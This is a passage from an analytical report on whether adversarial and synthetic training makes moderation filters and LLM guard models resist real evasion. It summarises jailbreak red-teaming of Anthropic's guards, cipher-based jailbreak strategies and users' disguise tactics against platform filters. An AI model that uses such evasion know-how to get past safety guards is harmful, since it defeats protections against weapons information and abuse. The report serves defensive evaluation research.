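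Two other parts of their process relate more directly to evasion. Before each release, staff looked for the model's weaknesses by hand (red-teaming). They found, for example, that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The researchers then patched such weaknesses with synthetic examples, much as in adversarial retraining, but they did not publish a before-and-after test for each patch.

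They also used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine which production texts people label. The procedure favoured texts scored as probably harmful and texts with uncertain scores, and added some at random. About 40% of the chosen texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. But if a disguise gives a harmful text a confidently harmless score, only the random portion can pick it up.

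### A gain in Gmail with several possible causes

In 2023, Google reported that RETVec, a new text encoder designed to resist disguised text, had improved Gmail's spam classifier on live traffic. Published results from live traffic are rare for such systems. An encoder converts words into the numbers that a classifier uses. Many encoders rely on a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelling can turn a familiar word into an unknown one.

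*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that reads up to 16 characters of each word, writes each character as a binary number, and uses a small network to condense the result into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages. A program made 20 copies of each word and added random typing errors to 16 of them, using 22 kinds of error. The network learned to give different copies of the same word similar numbers.

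This differs from adversarial retraining because the generated misspellings have no "harmful" or "harmless" label. The encoder learns from them that two spellings belong to the same word, and the classifier learns separately which words suggest spam. The encoder therefore can't learn from this training that odd spelling means harm.

According to Google, replacing the old encoder with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut use of Google's machine-learning processors by 83%. The spammers had a financial motive to evade the filter and used tricks such as look-alike and invisible characters. False positives fell as detection rose, so the classifier can't have achieved the gain simply by flagging more mail.

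The Gmail result doesn't isolate the effect of the generated misspellings, because Google replaced the whole encoder. Reading characters directly might have helped even without training on misspellings, especially in languages that the old encoder handled badly. Google also says that RETVec allows a smaller classifier, and the saving in processor use suggests that Gmail used one. A better control would have been the same encoder trained only on correctly spelled words. Bursztein and colleagues tested a version without the trained network on public datasets, and it averaged 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the full encoder. Google reports no such comparison for Gmail.

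Google also gives no separate figure for disguised spam. Suppose that 30% of spam is disguised and that the old classifier caught half of the disguised spam and half of the rest. A 38% improvement would raise the overall detection rate to 69%. The new classifier could reach that rate by catching 90% of disguised spam and 60% of the rest. It could also reach it by catching 77% of ordinary spam and still only 50% of disguised spam, in which case the encoder would not have helped against evasion.

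It is unclear what Google's 38% figure measures. If it is a relative increase in recall, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison, since a 38% increase on anything higher would put recall above 100%. In that case, the comparison may have covered only mail that was hard to classify. Google measured the result itself and does not say how it identified the spam that each version missed.

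Bursztein and colleagues' public tests do isolate resistance to misspelling, but they are less like moderation. When one word in five contained a typing error, models using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than models using other encoders. The texts were news stories, product and business reviews, and commands to a virtual assistant, and most of the errors were random and similar to those in training.

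### Generated attacks, human attackers and production traffic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published results on all three for a set of guard models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained these guards to block information that could help people make chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model write requests and answers on each topic. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, had a language model write further attacks, and added a pool of harmless texts.

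The table compares the results, including those from a public challenge described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a field.

| Test | Guards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attacks, including types left out of training | Improved guards for chemical weapons | Blocked over 95%, compared with 14% without guards |
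| Two months of attacks by people offered rewards | Strict prototype | No universal jailbreak from 183 active participants |
| One-week public challenge | Guards for chemical weapons | Four of 339 participants answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| 5,000 conversations from production traffic | Improved guards | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for a system offered to the public, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Sharma and colleagues did not put the improved guards through the same two-month programme.

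They tested several systems on a sample of prompts from that programme. About 14% of these attempts succeeded against Claude without guards and 0.5% with the prototype, a reduction of 96%. On generated attacks, the improved guards lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a reduction of 95%. The generated test was therefore a good guide to the average reduction on human attempts, although the close match may be partly luck because the two systems differed so much in strictness. A version of the improved guards for the prototype's topics did better than the prototype on the human prompts, with a false positive rate of about 1.7% on production traffic. That comparison may favour the improved guards, because the people who wrote the prompts had been trying to defeat the prototype.

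The generated test was worse at predicting what a determined person could do. No single type of generated attack got answers to all ten questions in that test, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the guards would also stop universal jailbreaks. In the public challenge, nobody got answers to all the questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, compared with 10,000 prompts in the generated test, and could change their approach after each reply. They also needed to find only one reliable method, and a low average miss rate provides little protection against that.

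The challenge was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the guards unchanged throughout the week. In normal use, an operator could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the guards.

The production test measured how much the guards increased refusals. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. This shows that the guards would inconvenience few ordinary users. It does not show whether they would catch real evasion, because Sharma and colleagues did not estimate how many harmful requests in those conversations the guards missed.

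None of these tests measures what the generated disguises added, because they compare Claude with and without guards. Sharma and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where training guards with more kinds of disguise generally improved recall on the generated attacks at a fixed limit on false positives. The effect on human attacks is unknown. Sharma and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments in which they trained a chatbot itself on successful attacks, and found that what it learned did not reliably transfer to new settings, such as from text to computer code.

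In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later versions on human attacks and production traffic. They counted a high-risk failure when one method got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Human attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
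| One guard that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, it would have had about four failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The results also depend on who attacks. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system, although nobody in the programme did.

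The first improvement came from changes to the guard rather than from better training data. For the second system, Cunningham and colleagues reused the kind of guard that had screened requests and had it read each reply alongside the request, so it could recognise harmful content that looked harmless on its own. It was also larger than the guard that had previously checked replies. Both systems used synthetic training data, which a developer who saw only the fall in failures might have credited for the improvement.

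Some later guards also appear to have learned from human attacks. One comparison used about 7,000 exchanges written only by attackers whose work had never been in the training data. This sensible precaution, similar to the one Vidgen and colleagues took with their annotators, implies that other attackers' work was used for training. The results therefore can't be credited to synthetic data alone.

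Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of production traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records a guard's decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries, which would include any real attacks the guard caught. The false positive rate is therefore unlikely to be above 0.05%. The miss rate can't be estimated from this figure because it counts only flagged queries.

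### Reports that mention evasion

Some more recent reports from operators discuss evasion directly but do not measure it separately. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the gaming platform's chat filter uses small specialised models trained on both simulated and real messages. In March 2026, Roblox announced a further stage, in which much larger models decide cases that the small ones cannot classify confidently. Roblox says the combined filter is better at detecting letters replaced with symbols and "more sophisticated attempts to bypass our filters".

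The only figure it gives for missed messages is a twentyfold reduction in those that share or request personal information. The figure combines plain and disguised messages, and it could mean a fall from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%. It isn't evidence for training on simulated messages, because the filter was already using them before the change. The new stage has a limitation similar to active learning's, since a disguised message that the small models confidently pass never reaches the larger ones.

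In an earlier report that also lacks a baseline, Roblox (2025) states that its improved filter for personal information produced 30% fewer false positives and handled 370,000 requests per second at peak times. If the old filter had wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests, the improvement would have prevented about 110 errors per second at the peak. At 0.001%, it would have prevented about one per second.

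Operators have reason to leave out such details, since evaders could use precise miss rates for each type of disguise to choose which ones to try. Sharma and colleagues say they withheld some details to protect their system. But companies are also more likely to announce an update that reduced errors than one that made no difference, so published gains are probably larger than the average gain from such updates.

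*Yuvion LLM* (2026), which goes further in separating evasive from ordinary content, describes a content-safety model trained partly on adversarial examples. The model was tested on public datasets, a purpose-built adversarial benchmark and in-house business benchmarks. Its larger version scored 86.1% on the industrial deployment tests, compared with 80.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, this compares two different models rather than the same model trained with and without adversarial examples. *Yuvion VL* (2026) describes a related model for images. Its developers look for the model's failures and generate new training examples that imitate real evasion, such as partly hidden objects and altered logos. The paper's headline results also compare the model with other companies' models.

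Training on an operator's own records may not be enough. *EvoHarmBench* began with 5,002 real evasive posts that had passed platforms' filters before users reported them. It found that fine-tuning three small models on platform moderation data gave little or no protection against repeatedly rewritten text.

### Testing a deployed filter from outside

Researchers can test some deployed filters without the operator's data. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the filter that the live-streaming platform Twitch offers to people who run channels. They set up test channels that only they could see, so nobody else would read the hateful comments. One program posted comments, a second recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded AutoMod's notices about the ones it held back.

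They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

| Source of comments | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues' human attacks | 41% | 41% |
| Social Bias Frames (online posts) | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen (generated statements) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

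Twitch's AutoMod blocked the same share of hateful and harmless comments from Vidgen and colleagues' collection, which is no better than chance. It seemed to rely heavily on slurs. When the researchers replaced the targeted group's name with a slur in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked at least 89.5% of a set of harmless comments that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's rules allow such uses.

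To test evasion, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise 50 offensive phrases in six ways. AutoMod caught every undisguised phrase, but as few as 4% with some disguises. It did better on a few very common slurs, recognising them in all but one of the disguised forms. The audit shows that AutoMod was easy to evade, but neither this test nor the overall recall of 22% estimates how much it missed in Twitch's own chats.

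An outsider can't retrain AutoMod or find out exactly what it learned from, but the same method could test an operator's claim about an update. Researchers would send the same set of real evasive comments, plain versions of them and harmless comments before and after the update. If the filter caught more of the evasive comments without blocking more of the harmless ones, the update would have improved detection of real evasion, though the test wouldn't show why. The set would have to stay private so that the operator couldn't train on it. Such tests are difficult to run in practice. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' programs, which forced the researchers to create 30 accounts, and posting the comments broke its terms of service.

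Researchers can study a moderation filter without posting anything harmful by observing real users. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* analyzes about 2 million messages from 105,214 players, extracted from video of the public chat in four games recorded during 2024 and 2025. Roblox replaces blocked words with hash marks, so the recordings show where the filter acted and what it let through. About 4% of the messages contained masked text.

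The study does not give a miss rate. A language model picked out suspicious conversations for people to read, and it found only about 71% of the unsafe messages in a test sample. But the recordings show kinds of evasion that a generator might not cover. Among 94 players whose messages the filter had previously masked, the most common tactic was to spread a message over several lines. A generator that disguises one message at a time can't produce this, and a filter that judges each message separately may have nothing to detect. Because the recordings predate the filter that Roblox announced in March 2026, repeating them would independently test whether the new filter catches more of the evasion that players use.

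## Whether gains last once evaders respond

When a platform starts using a retrained filter, some users find that their usual disguise no longer works. They may give up, reword the post so that it breaks no rule, or try another disguise. Even if retraining improves detection of existing evasive posts, the gain can therefore shrink as users change their posts.

### How a filter changes the posts it receives

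Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that people can react to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. One designs a classifier. The other knows something about the classifier and can change an input before it is classified, and does so when a favourable decision is worth more than what they give up to make the change.

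Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply this to users who want to join a harmful trend, such as election misinformation. In their model,

payoff = (benefit of following the trend, if the filter passes the post) − c × (distance from the original message)²

where c measures how costly it is for that user to alter a message. If the filter blocks the version a user would most like to publish, the user's best move is usually to the closest version that the filter allows. If it also blocks the original message and changing it would cost too much, the user leaves it alone. The model therefore predicts that altered posts will collect just inside the filter's boundary. When retraining moves the boundary, everyone who can afford to follow it will do so.

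Real users don't know exactly what a filter will catch, but they can learn from their own failures and from each other, which can shrink the gain from retraining. Suppose that last month users wrote 800 evasive posts with altered spellings and 200 with code words, and the old filter missed half of each. Retraining on generated misspellings cuts the miss rate for altered spellings to 10% but leaves the rate for code words at 50%.

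| | Altered spellings | Code words | Posts missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, last month's posts | 800 | 200 | 500 | 50% |
| New filter, last month's posts | 800 | 200 | 180 | 18% |
| New filter, half the misspellers switch to code words | 400 | 600 | 340 | 34% |
| New filter, half the misspellers give up | 400 | 200 | 140 | 23% |

A test on last month's posts would correctly show a gain of 32 percentage points. If half the people who altered their spelling switch to code words, the gain falls to 16 points. If they give up instead, the miss rate also rises, from 18% to 23%, but fewer harmful posts get through than in any other row. An operator who watched only the miss rate would wrongly see this outcome as a partial failure.

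The developer can retrain on code words next, and users can switch tactics again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cycles in general, with strategic classification as a special case. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining no longer changes it. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining reaches a stable model whose error is close to the lowest possible.

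*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) surveys later results that also rely on such conditions, which typically limit how much the data can shift when the model changes. Moderation may not meet them, since blocking one word can make a whole community switch to another. Even a stable filter could miss many posts if no other filter would do better on the posts evaders write in response to the stable one.

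### A second attack on a retrained classifier

Researchers can study this response most directly by letting people attack a model, retraining it, and letting them attack it again, as in successive Dynabench rounds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, also recorded how long each successful attack took. Given a short story excerpt and a next sentence written by a language model, their classifier predicted whether that sentence described a character being injured. They added three kinds of attack to its training data.

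1. Contractors wrote attacks by hand, with the classifier's score on screen. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed as harmless. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

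Each time, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary examples, so the training set stayed the same size. Contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers. The table shows the average time they needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three additions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
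| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases. In a larger test with the tool, the time also rose with each addition, including the paraphrases, so the generated cases probably helped. But the doubling reflects human and generated attacks together.

Retraining did not visibly worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The false positive rate was 25.5% before retraining and 24.5% after. That rate is tolerable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but not for a platform, which would block about a quarter of its users' harmless posts. With a more lenient threshold, contractors would probably have found failures sooner.

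Ziegler and colleagues concluded that retraining had made the classifier more robust but had not eliminated its failures. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses predated retraining. The failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each version without knowing which was which. The worst from the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

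The contractors, more than the classifier, may explain why the failures were milder. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently.

### Cost as a measure of protection

A retrained model might catch a whole set of attacks that worked against an earlier model and still fail within minutes against someone trying something new. The time or money needed to find a new evasion is closer to what an evader cares about. Raising the average time from 20 minutes to 44 will often stop someone willing to spend half an hour getting a post through, but it won't stop someone willing to spend a day.

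Attack time can also reveal differences between models that rarely fail. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the four versions of the classifier each missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, too few to tell them apart, but attack times differed clearly between the original and final versions.

The relevant measure of an evader's effort is time per post, which depends on how often the evader can reuse a disguise. If a disguise takes 44 minutes to find and works for 1,000 posts, the evader spends less than three seconds per post. If the platform blocks it after ten posts, the evader spends more than four minutes per post. Blocking a disguise quickly can therefore matter more than making it harder to find.

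How long evasion takes also depends on the evader's tools. Contractors with the rewriting tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes that unaided contractors had needed to beat the original. The tool thus cancelled most of the protection that retraining had added. Evaders can now ask a language model for rewrites, so times measured with unaided people may greatly overstate the protection a classifier gives.

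Evaders may also lose readers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* used GPT-4o-mini to estimate this loss, altering 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways. With an average of 2.7 code words per sentence, the model failed to recognise half of the sentences as misinformation. But when asked to work out what the altered words meant, it succeeded only 40% of the time with even a single code word. By contrast, it could usually reconstruct unfamiliar misspellings, but it still flagged more than 80% of those sentences after the heaviest alterations.

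By this estimate, people lose much of their audience when a filter forces them to switch from misspellings to code words, even if the filter catches none of the new posts. However, the estimate used a model in place of human readers, and the model had no shared history with the writer. In a community that already knows a code word, a writer who uses it loses almost no readers.

### Changing disguises on real platforms

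In the best-known field example, Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by changing the spelling. Chancellor and colleagues studied this behaviour in *#thyghgapp* (2016), named after a variant of "thighgap". Georgia Tech's own account, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that posts with these variants discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. The people most committed to the community may have been the most likely to adopt new spellings, so this difference doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone's posts more extreme.

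Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. Evasion may not be the only reason. They note that distinctive language also builds solidarity and sets a community apart from outsiders, so new spellings could keep appearing even if the filter never changed.

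Instagram was restricting particular tags, and a tag restriction is easier to evade than a trained classifier. A model that had learned from many misspellings of "anorexia" might well recognise a new one. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes spellings such as "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", but also pictures of deer and fawns, which romanticise frailty, and coded uses of sound. The model would be less useful against these images and sounds. The meanings of such signals also change with cultural events, so an innocuous image can become a signal after a model's training data was collected.

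Other studies suggest that evasion is a small part of what people post, even on sensitive subjects. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found that only 10 of 612 TikTok hashtags related to eating disorders were meant to evade moderation. All 10 were in the part of the network devoted to recovery, where people looking for support could come across them. *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,333 TikTok hashtags related to drugs and alcohol and concluded that these communities had formed around shared interests rather than through widespread evasion.

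Both studies could count only the evasion they recognised. Bouzoubaa and colleagues also discarded hashtags with few links to others, and this step would probably have removed a new code word used by a small group.

Video makers disguise more than their tags. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, the study of Douyin and Kwai, examined 1,755 videos that were potentially harmful to teenagers. About 11% used euphemisms or misleadingly positive descriptions, such as "dimple art" for self-harm, and 23% added distractions such as irrelevant slogans, emoji or visual effects. Disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to stay online through their first month. Enforcement can therefore raise the share of disguised videos among those that remain, even if video makers don't change their behavior.

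### Retraining after a few new attacks

If disguises keep changing, a developer could respond quickly to new ones instead of trying to anticipate them all. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on guard models in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example from each of up to six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 variants of each, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the 2024 guard model Llama Guard 2 on the examples, the variants and ordinary prompts.

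On further attacks using the same strategies, the average success rate fell by 99.6%. Success fell by 93.6% on altered versions of each strategy that the researchers had left out of training. For example, one strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes during training and in Morse code in the test. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts, although this may be partly because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat.

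Peng and colleagues also tested whether the generated variants helped more than simply having more training data. Across the seen and unseen versions combined, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when they repeated the original examples to make the training set equally large, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the generated variants. Casula and Tonelli had found no such advantage over repetition in their experiments on offensive posts. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues started with a single example of each strategy, whereas Casula and Tonelli had at least 500 real posts.

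A language model wrote text-matching rules from the same examples, and a filter using those rules did well on the seen versions but considerably worse on the unseen ones. Retraining therefore seems to have taught the guard more than the wording of the examples.

The unseen versions were still variations on known strategies, and the researchers chose them in advance. The researchers did not test a completely new strategy or attackers who change their approach after studying the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the response works may be able to design attacks around it.

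The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check can find it, which may be realistic for a chatbot that has given out dangerous instructions but is less realistic for a code word that moderators don't understand. Learning from a few failures is also acceptable only when each one does limited harm, as with most spam and much abuse, but not requests for help with weapons.

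DARWIN keeps its generator running instead of waiting for new attacks to appear, but its final guard still missed about a quarter of the attacks from left-out families. Studies from 2025 and 2026, including Anthropic's public challenge, also found that attackers who adapt can defeat defences that scored well on fixed tests.

### Evaders who do not adapt

Many people who evade a filter are not determined attackers, so a gain in detecting known disguises can last against them. Someone who types "suic1de" out of habit may never learn that the filter now detects it, and someone whose insult disappears may not care enough to try again.

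Evidence from Facebook somewhat supports this. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments. They compared comments that scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with very similar ones just below it. After Facebook deleted a comment and warned the user, it hid or deleted fewer of that user's later comments. The user's activity also fell but gradually recovered, so the effect was not simply due to people leaving.

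A fall in recorded rule-breaking could reflect either compliance or better-disguised violations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who had learned to evade the filter would appear to have reformed.

Hiding comments, as opposed to deleting them, had no significant effect on what the commenters did next. A silent filter may therefore give evaders less reason to adapt, though it also does less to discourage rule-breaking. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found a similar result in a trial with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Hiding offensive posts from half of the users cut that group's views of such posts by 95%, but did not significantly change how much offensive content they wrote. This is weaker evidence about evasion,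 because the experiment changed what people saw and not what happened to their own posts.

A drop in harmful content can also last for months under strong enforcement. In the study of Douyin and Kwai, 13% to 15% of the videos recommended to two simulated teenage accounts in July 2025 were potentially harmful. After a nationwide crackdown in China that September, the share fell to about 3% in October and was 3% to 4% in December. However, the crackdown involved more than better filters. The researchers also identified harmful videos with their own classifier, which could have missed new disguises.

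Casual users can also adapt by copying what works for others. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) models this as a form of natural selection, in which new coded expressions appear, combine and spread if they get past the filter. In an earlier simulation, *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), language models play both the users and the supervisor who enforces the rules. Simulations can't show how quickly real users would adapt, but they illustrate how a few inventive users could erode a detection gain by spreading expressions that most users wouldn't have devised themselves.

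Blocking an old disguise can still be worthwhile after the inventive users have abandoned it, because others keep using it and anyone could return to it. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier, which was trained on all the earlier attacks, resisted attacks aimed at previous versions. A developer who trained only on the newest disguises might lose that protection.

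## How to test a claim of transfer

An operator could settle much of the question with one controlled experiment. The operator would train the same moderation model with different additions to the training data, set every version to the same false positive rate, and compare their recall on evasive posts that users wrote later.

### Five training sets

Suppose a developer has a generator and 500 real evasive posts. The experiment needs five versions of the model, or arms, that differ only in what the developer adds to the original training data.

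| Arm | Harmful examples added | Harmless examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Ordinary | 2,000 plainly worded posts | 2,000 plainly worded posts |
| Generated | 2,000 generated cases | 2,000 posts altered by the generator |
| Real | 500 real evasive posts, four copies of each | 500 real posts with unusual spelling or wording, four copies of each |
| Mixed | 500 real evasive posts and 1,500 generated cases | 500 real posts with unusual spelling or wording and 1,500 altered by the generator |

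The main comparison is between the generated and ordinary arms. Ideally, the ordinary posts are the originals that the generator disguised, so the two arms differ only in the disguise. If the generated arm beats the baseline but not the ordinary arm, any additional examples might have helped as much.

Comparing the mixed arm with the real arm shows whether generated cases help a developer who already has some real ones. Markov and colleagues' results on OpenAI's traffic did not settle this question. The repeated copies keep the two arms the same size.

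The developer should train each arm about five times with different random seeds, since two runs on identical data can differ by a few points.

### One false positive rate

Each model gets its own threshold, chosen so that all the models flag the same share of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds for several guards so that each flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 harmless posts produces about 100 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value.

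People have to read the flagged posts, because some will be harmful. If 0.04% of traffic is harmful, the sample contains about 40 harmful posts. A model that catches 34 of them and raises 100 false alarms flags 134 posts, and an operator who counted all 134 as mistakes would overstate the false positive rate by about a third.

A low rate on ordinary traffic can hide a high rate on unusual text. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one set and 26% of those in another, more difficult set. For a model trained on disguised text, the harmless posts most at risk are those that look odd:

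- Dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2019 in which models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.
- Reclaimed slurs and slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on queer slang, and both rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic.
- Typing errors, including those of people writing in a second language.

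The developer should decide beforehand how large a rise in false alarms would be unacceptable, then test each kind separately at the threshold already set on ordinary traffic. A lower overall false-alarm rate can't make up for blocking one group's ordinary speech.

### Evasion from after the training period

The test posts should be real evasive posts written after the newest item in any arm's training data and after any real examples the developer used to design the generator. Neither a random split nor a dataset's official test portion is enough. Fomin's classifiers did as well on official test portions as in cross-validation but worse on datasets left out of training, so testing only on the official portions would have missed this weakness.

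Later posts can still repeat earlier ones. The developer should undo simple disguises, compare the wording, and remove any test post that closely matches a training post from any arm. This makes the test stricter than real use, where people copy one another, so recall with the copies restored is also worth reporting.

Posts by the same person are not independent evidence either. Suppose the test set has 100 posts from 20 accounts, five from each, and the results for posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing 100 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 gives about 33, so the set is as informative as 33 posts from different people. Taking one post per account avoids the problem.

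Each of these controls rules out a different false explanation for a gain.

| False explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model flags more of everything | Same false positive rate for every arm |
| Any extra training data would have helped | Ordinary arm |
| The model flags odd-looking text | Altered harmless posts in training, and odd-looking harmless posts in the test |
| The model recognises wording it has seen | Later test posts, with near-duplicates removed |
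| The test contains only posts that the old model missed | Test posts chosen without regard to whether any one model caught them |
| One training run was lucky | Several runs of each arm |
| The researchers picked the most favourable result | Analysis fixed in advance |

Fixing the analysis means writing down the main comparison, the false positive rate, the smallest gain worth having, the rules for excluding posts and the date collection stops before anyone sees the results. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons. If none of the arms differed and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level.

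### Three million posts for a hundred

Estimating precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, requires reading only flagged posts. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the harmful posts the model missed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) therefore used two samples from the social network Bluesky: flagged content to estimate precision, and a random sample of the whole stream to estimate recall.

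Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels random sampling needs. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labelled posts.

Evasive posts are rarer still. In OpenAI's sample of prompts, 0.04% included self-harm, and in Wang and colleagues' sample of messages, 8.2% of the toxic ones were disguised. The two figures come from different services and different kinds of content, but together they give a rough idea of the scale:

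0.0004 × 0.082 = 0.0000328, or about 33 evasive posts per million

Finding 100 of them by random sampling would mean reading about 3 million posts. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 25,000 hours.

Even 100 evasive posts give only a rough estimate. If the model catches 60 of them, the usual 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 60% ± 10 points

This formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for small samples. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), such intervals for 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a model that catches all 100, giving an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. The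 Wilson interval is 50% to 69% for a model that catches 60 of the 100 posts and 96% to 100% for one that catches them all.

### Sampling by score

Labellers can find harmful posts faster if they read more of the posts that a model scores as risky. This distorts the sample, but the distortion can be corrected if every post had a known chance of selection. A post that had a 1 in 20 chance stands for 20 posts, so it gets a weight of 20. In general,

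recall = Σ (eᵢ × fᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ (eᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

where the sums cover all labelled posts, πᵢ is the chance that post i had of being selected, eᵢ is 1 if the post is evasive and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is 1 if the model under test flags it and 0 otherwise.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that makes an item's chance of selection roughly proportional to

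views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant lets even items with a score near zero be selected. Using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying on the score too heavily made the estimate less precise. In a simulation, the interval was 2.9 times as wide with the score raised to the fourth power as with the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

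Sampling by score works less well when the score is a poor guide to what the labellers are looking for. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used this method to find a classifier's errors. On one small medical dataset, sampling by score was slightly less efficient than random sampling. Dividing the data into groups and sampling by score within each group was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

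Evasive posts are likely to cause the same problem, because a good disguise lowers the score. The hypothetical example below covers 10 million posts, of which labellers read 25,000.

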